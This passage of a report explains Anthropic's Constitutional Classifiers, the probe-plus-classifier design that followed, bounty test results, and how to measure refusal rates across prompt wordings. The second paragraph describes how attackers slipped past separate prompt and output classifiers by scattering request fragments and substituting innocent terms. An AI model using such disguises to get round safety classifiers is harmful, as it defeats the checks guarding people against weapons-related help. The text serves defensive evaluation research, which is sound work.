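A separate classifier can stop a harmful answer that the model's training failed to prevent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The system also used 23.7% more computing power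 and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Attackers found two ways around separate prompt and output classifiers. Some split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless-looking text, so the prompt classifier missed it. Others had the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so the answer looked harmless to the output classifier, which couldn't see the prompt. These disguises made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with another. The smaller drop suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

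Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes the answer. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. This difference could be due to chance, because at the old rate testers would find about 4 weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on average and would have roughly a 20% chance of finding 2 or fewer. However, the change fits the way the earlier attacks worked, and the one method that defeated the new classifier on every test question took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for the old design.

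Running the combined classifier on every conversation took 50% more compute than the old system. Anthropic's final version therefore starts with a probe, which only calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in Claude's hidden states. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one alarming word is unlikely to trigger it. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the answer. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more jailbreaks than either alone.

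This version adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, roughly a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it uses the 0.38% reported for the original system, which is not a like-for-like comparison. The new rate is also far below the 1% and 5% false alarm rates in the RTV tests, though the traffic and the test prompts were very different.

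Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Unlike Derya and Sunar, the testers couldn't see the model's hidden states, so the results don't show that this probe would withstand an attacker with full access.

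These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clear rules may be harder to write for cyberattacks, where so much depends on who owns the system. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

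### Testing more than one wording

A model's refusal rate depends partly on the words in the test prompts, as the word-ranking study showed by replacing words with synonyms. A test full of blunt, alarming words can therefore make a model look safer against harmful requests, and more likely to refuse harmless ones, than the same test in milder language.

Uppaal and colleagues designed their benchmark to reduce this problem. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and four rewordings of the ambiguous version. On average, models answered all five wordings of the ambiguous prompt safely in 53% of the sets, answered all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture in 25%.

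Some of that mixture may be due to chance. Most of the models generated their answers with some randomness, and the researchers appear to have taken one answer per wording. If a model had a 90% chance of answering safely whatever the wording, five answers would still include both safe and unsafe ones 41% of the time. To separate the effect of wording from chance, researchers need to test each wording several times. Suppose a model refuses half the time overall. The variation is random if the model refuses every wording about half the time, and due to wording if it always refuses some wordings and never refuses others.

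Success rates also have to be reported with the number of attempts. Park and colleagues reported a 42% success rate for Llama when they allowed 20 rephrasings of each request. If all the requests were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, a single rephrasing would work only about 2.7% of the time. Both figures are useful, since 42% is closer to the risk from a persistent attacker and 2.7% is closer to the risk from a casual user.

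A good test would therefore include several wordings of each request, a paired harmless request that uses similar words, and repeated samples for every version. The results would include how often the model responds safely on average and how many requests it handles safely in every wording. Testing a detector would also require harmless prompts with alarming words and an attacker who knows how the detector works. Human checks matter too, especially for ambiguous requests. On those, Uppaal and colleagues' automatic grader differed from the average human rating of harm by 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while individual human raters differed from the other raters' average by 0.56.
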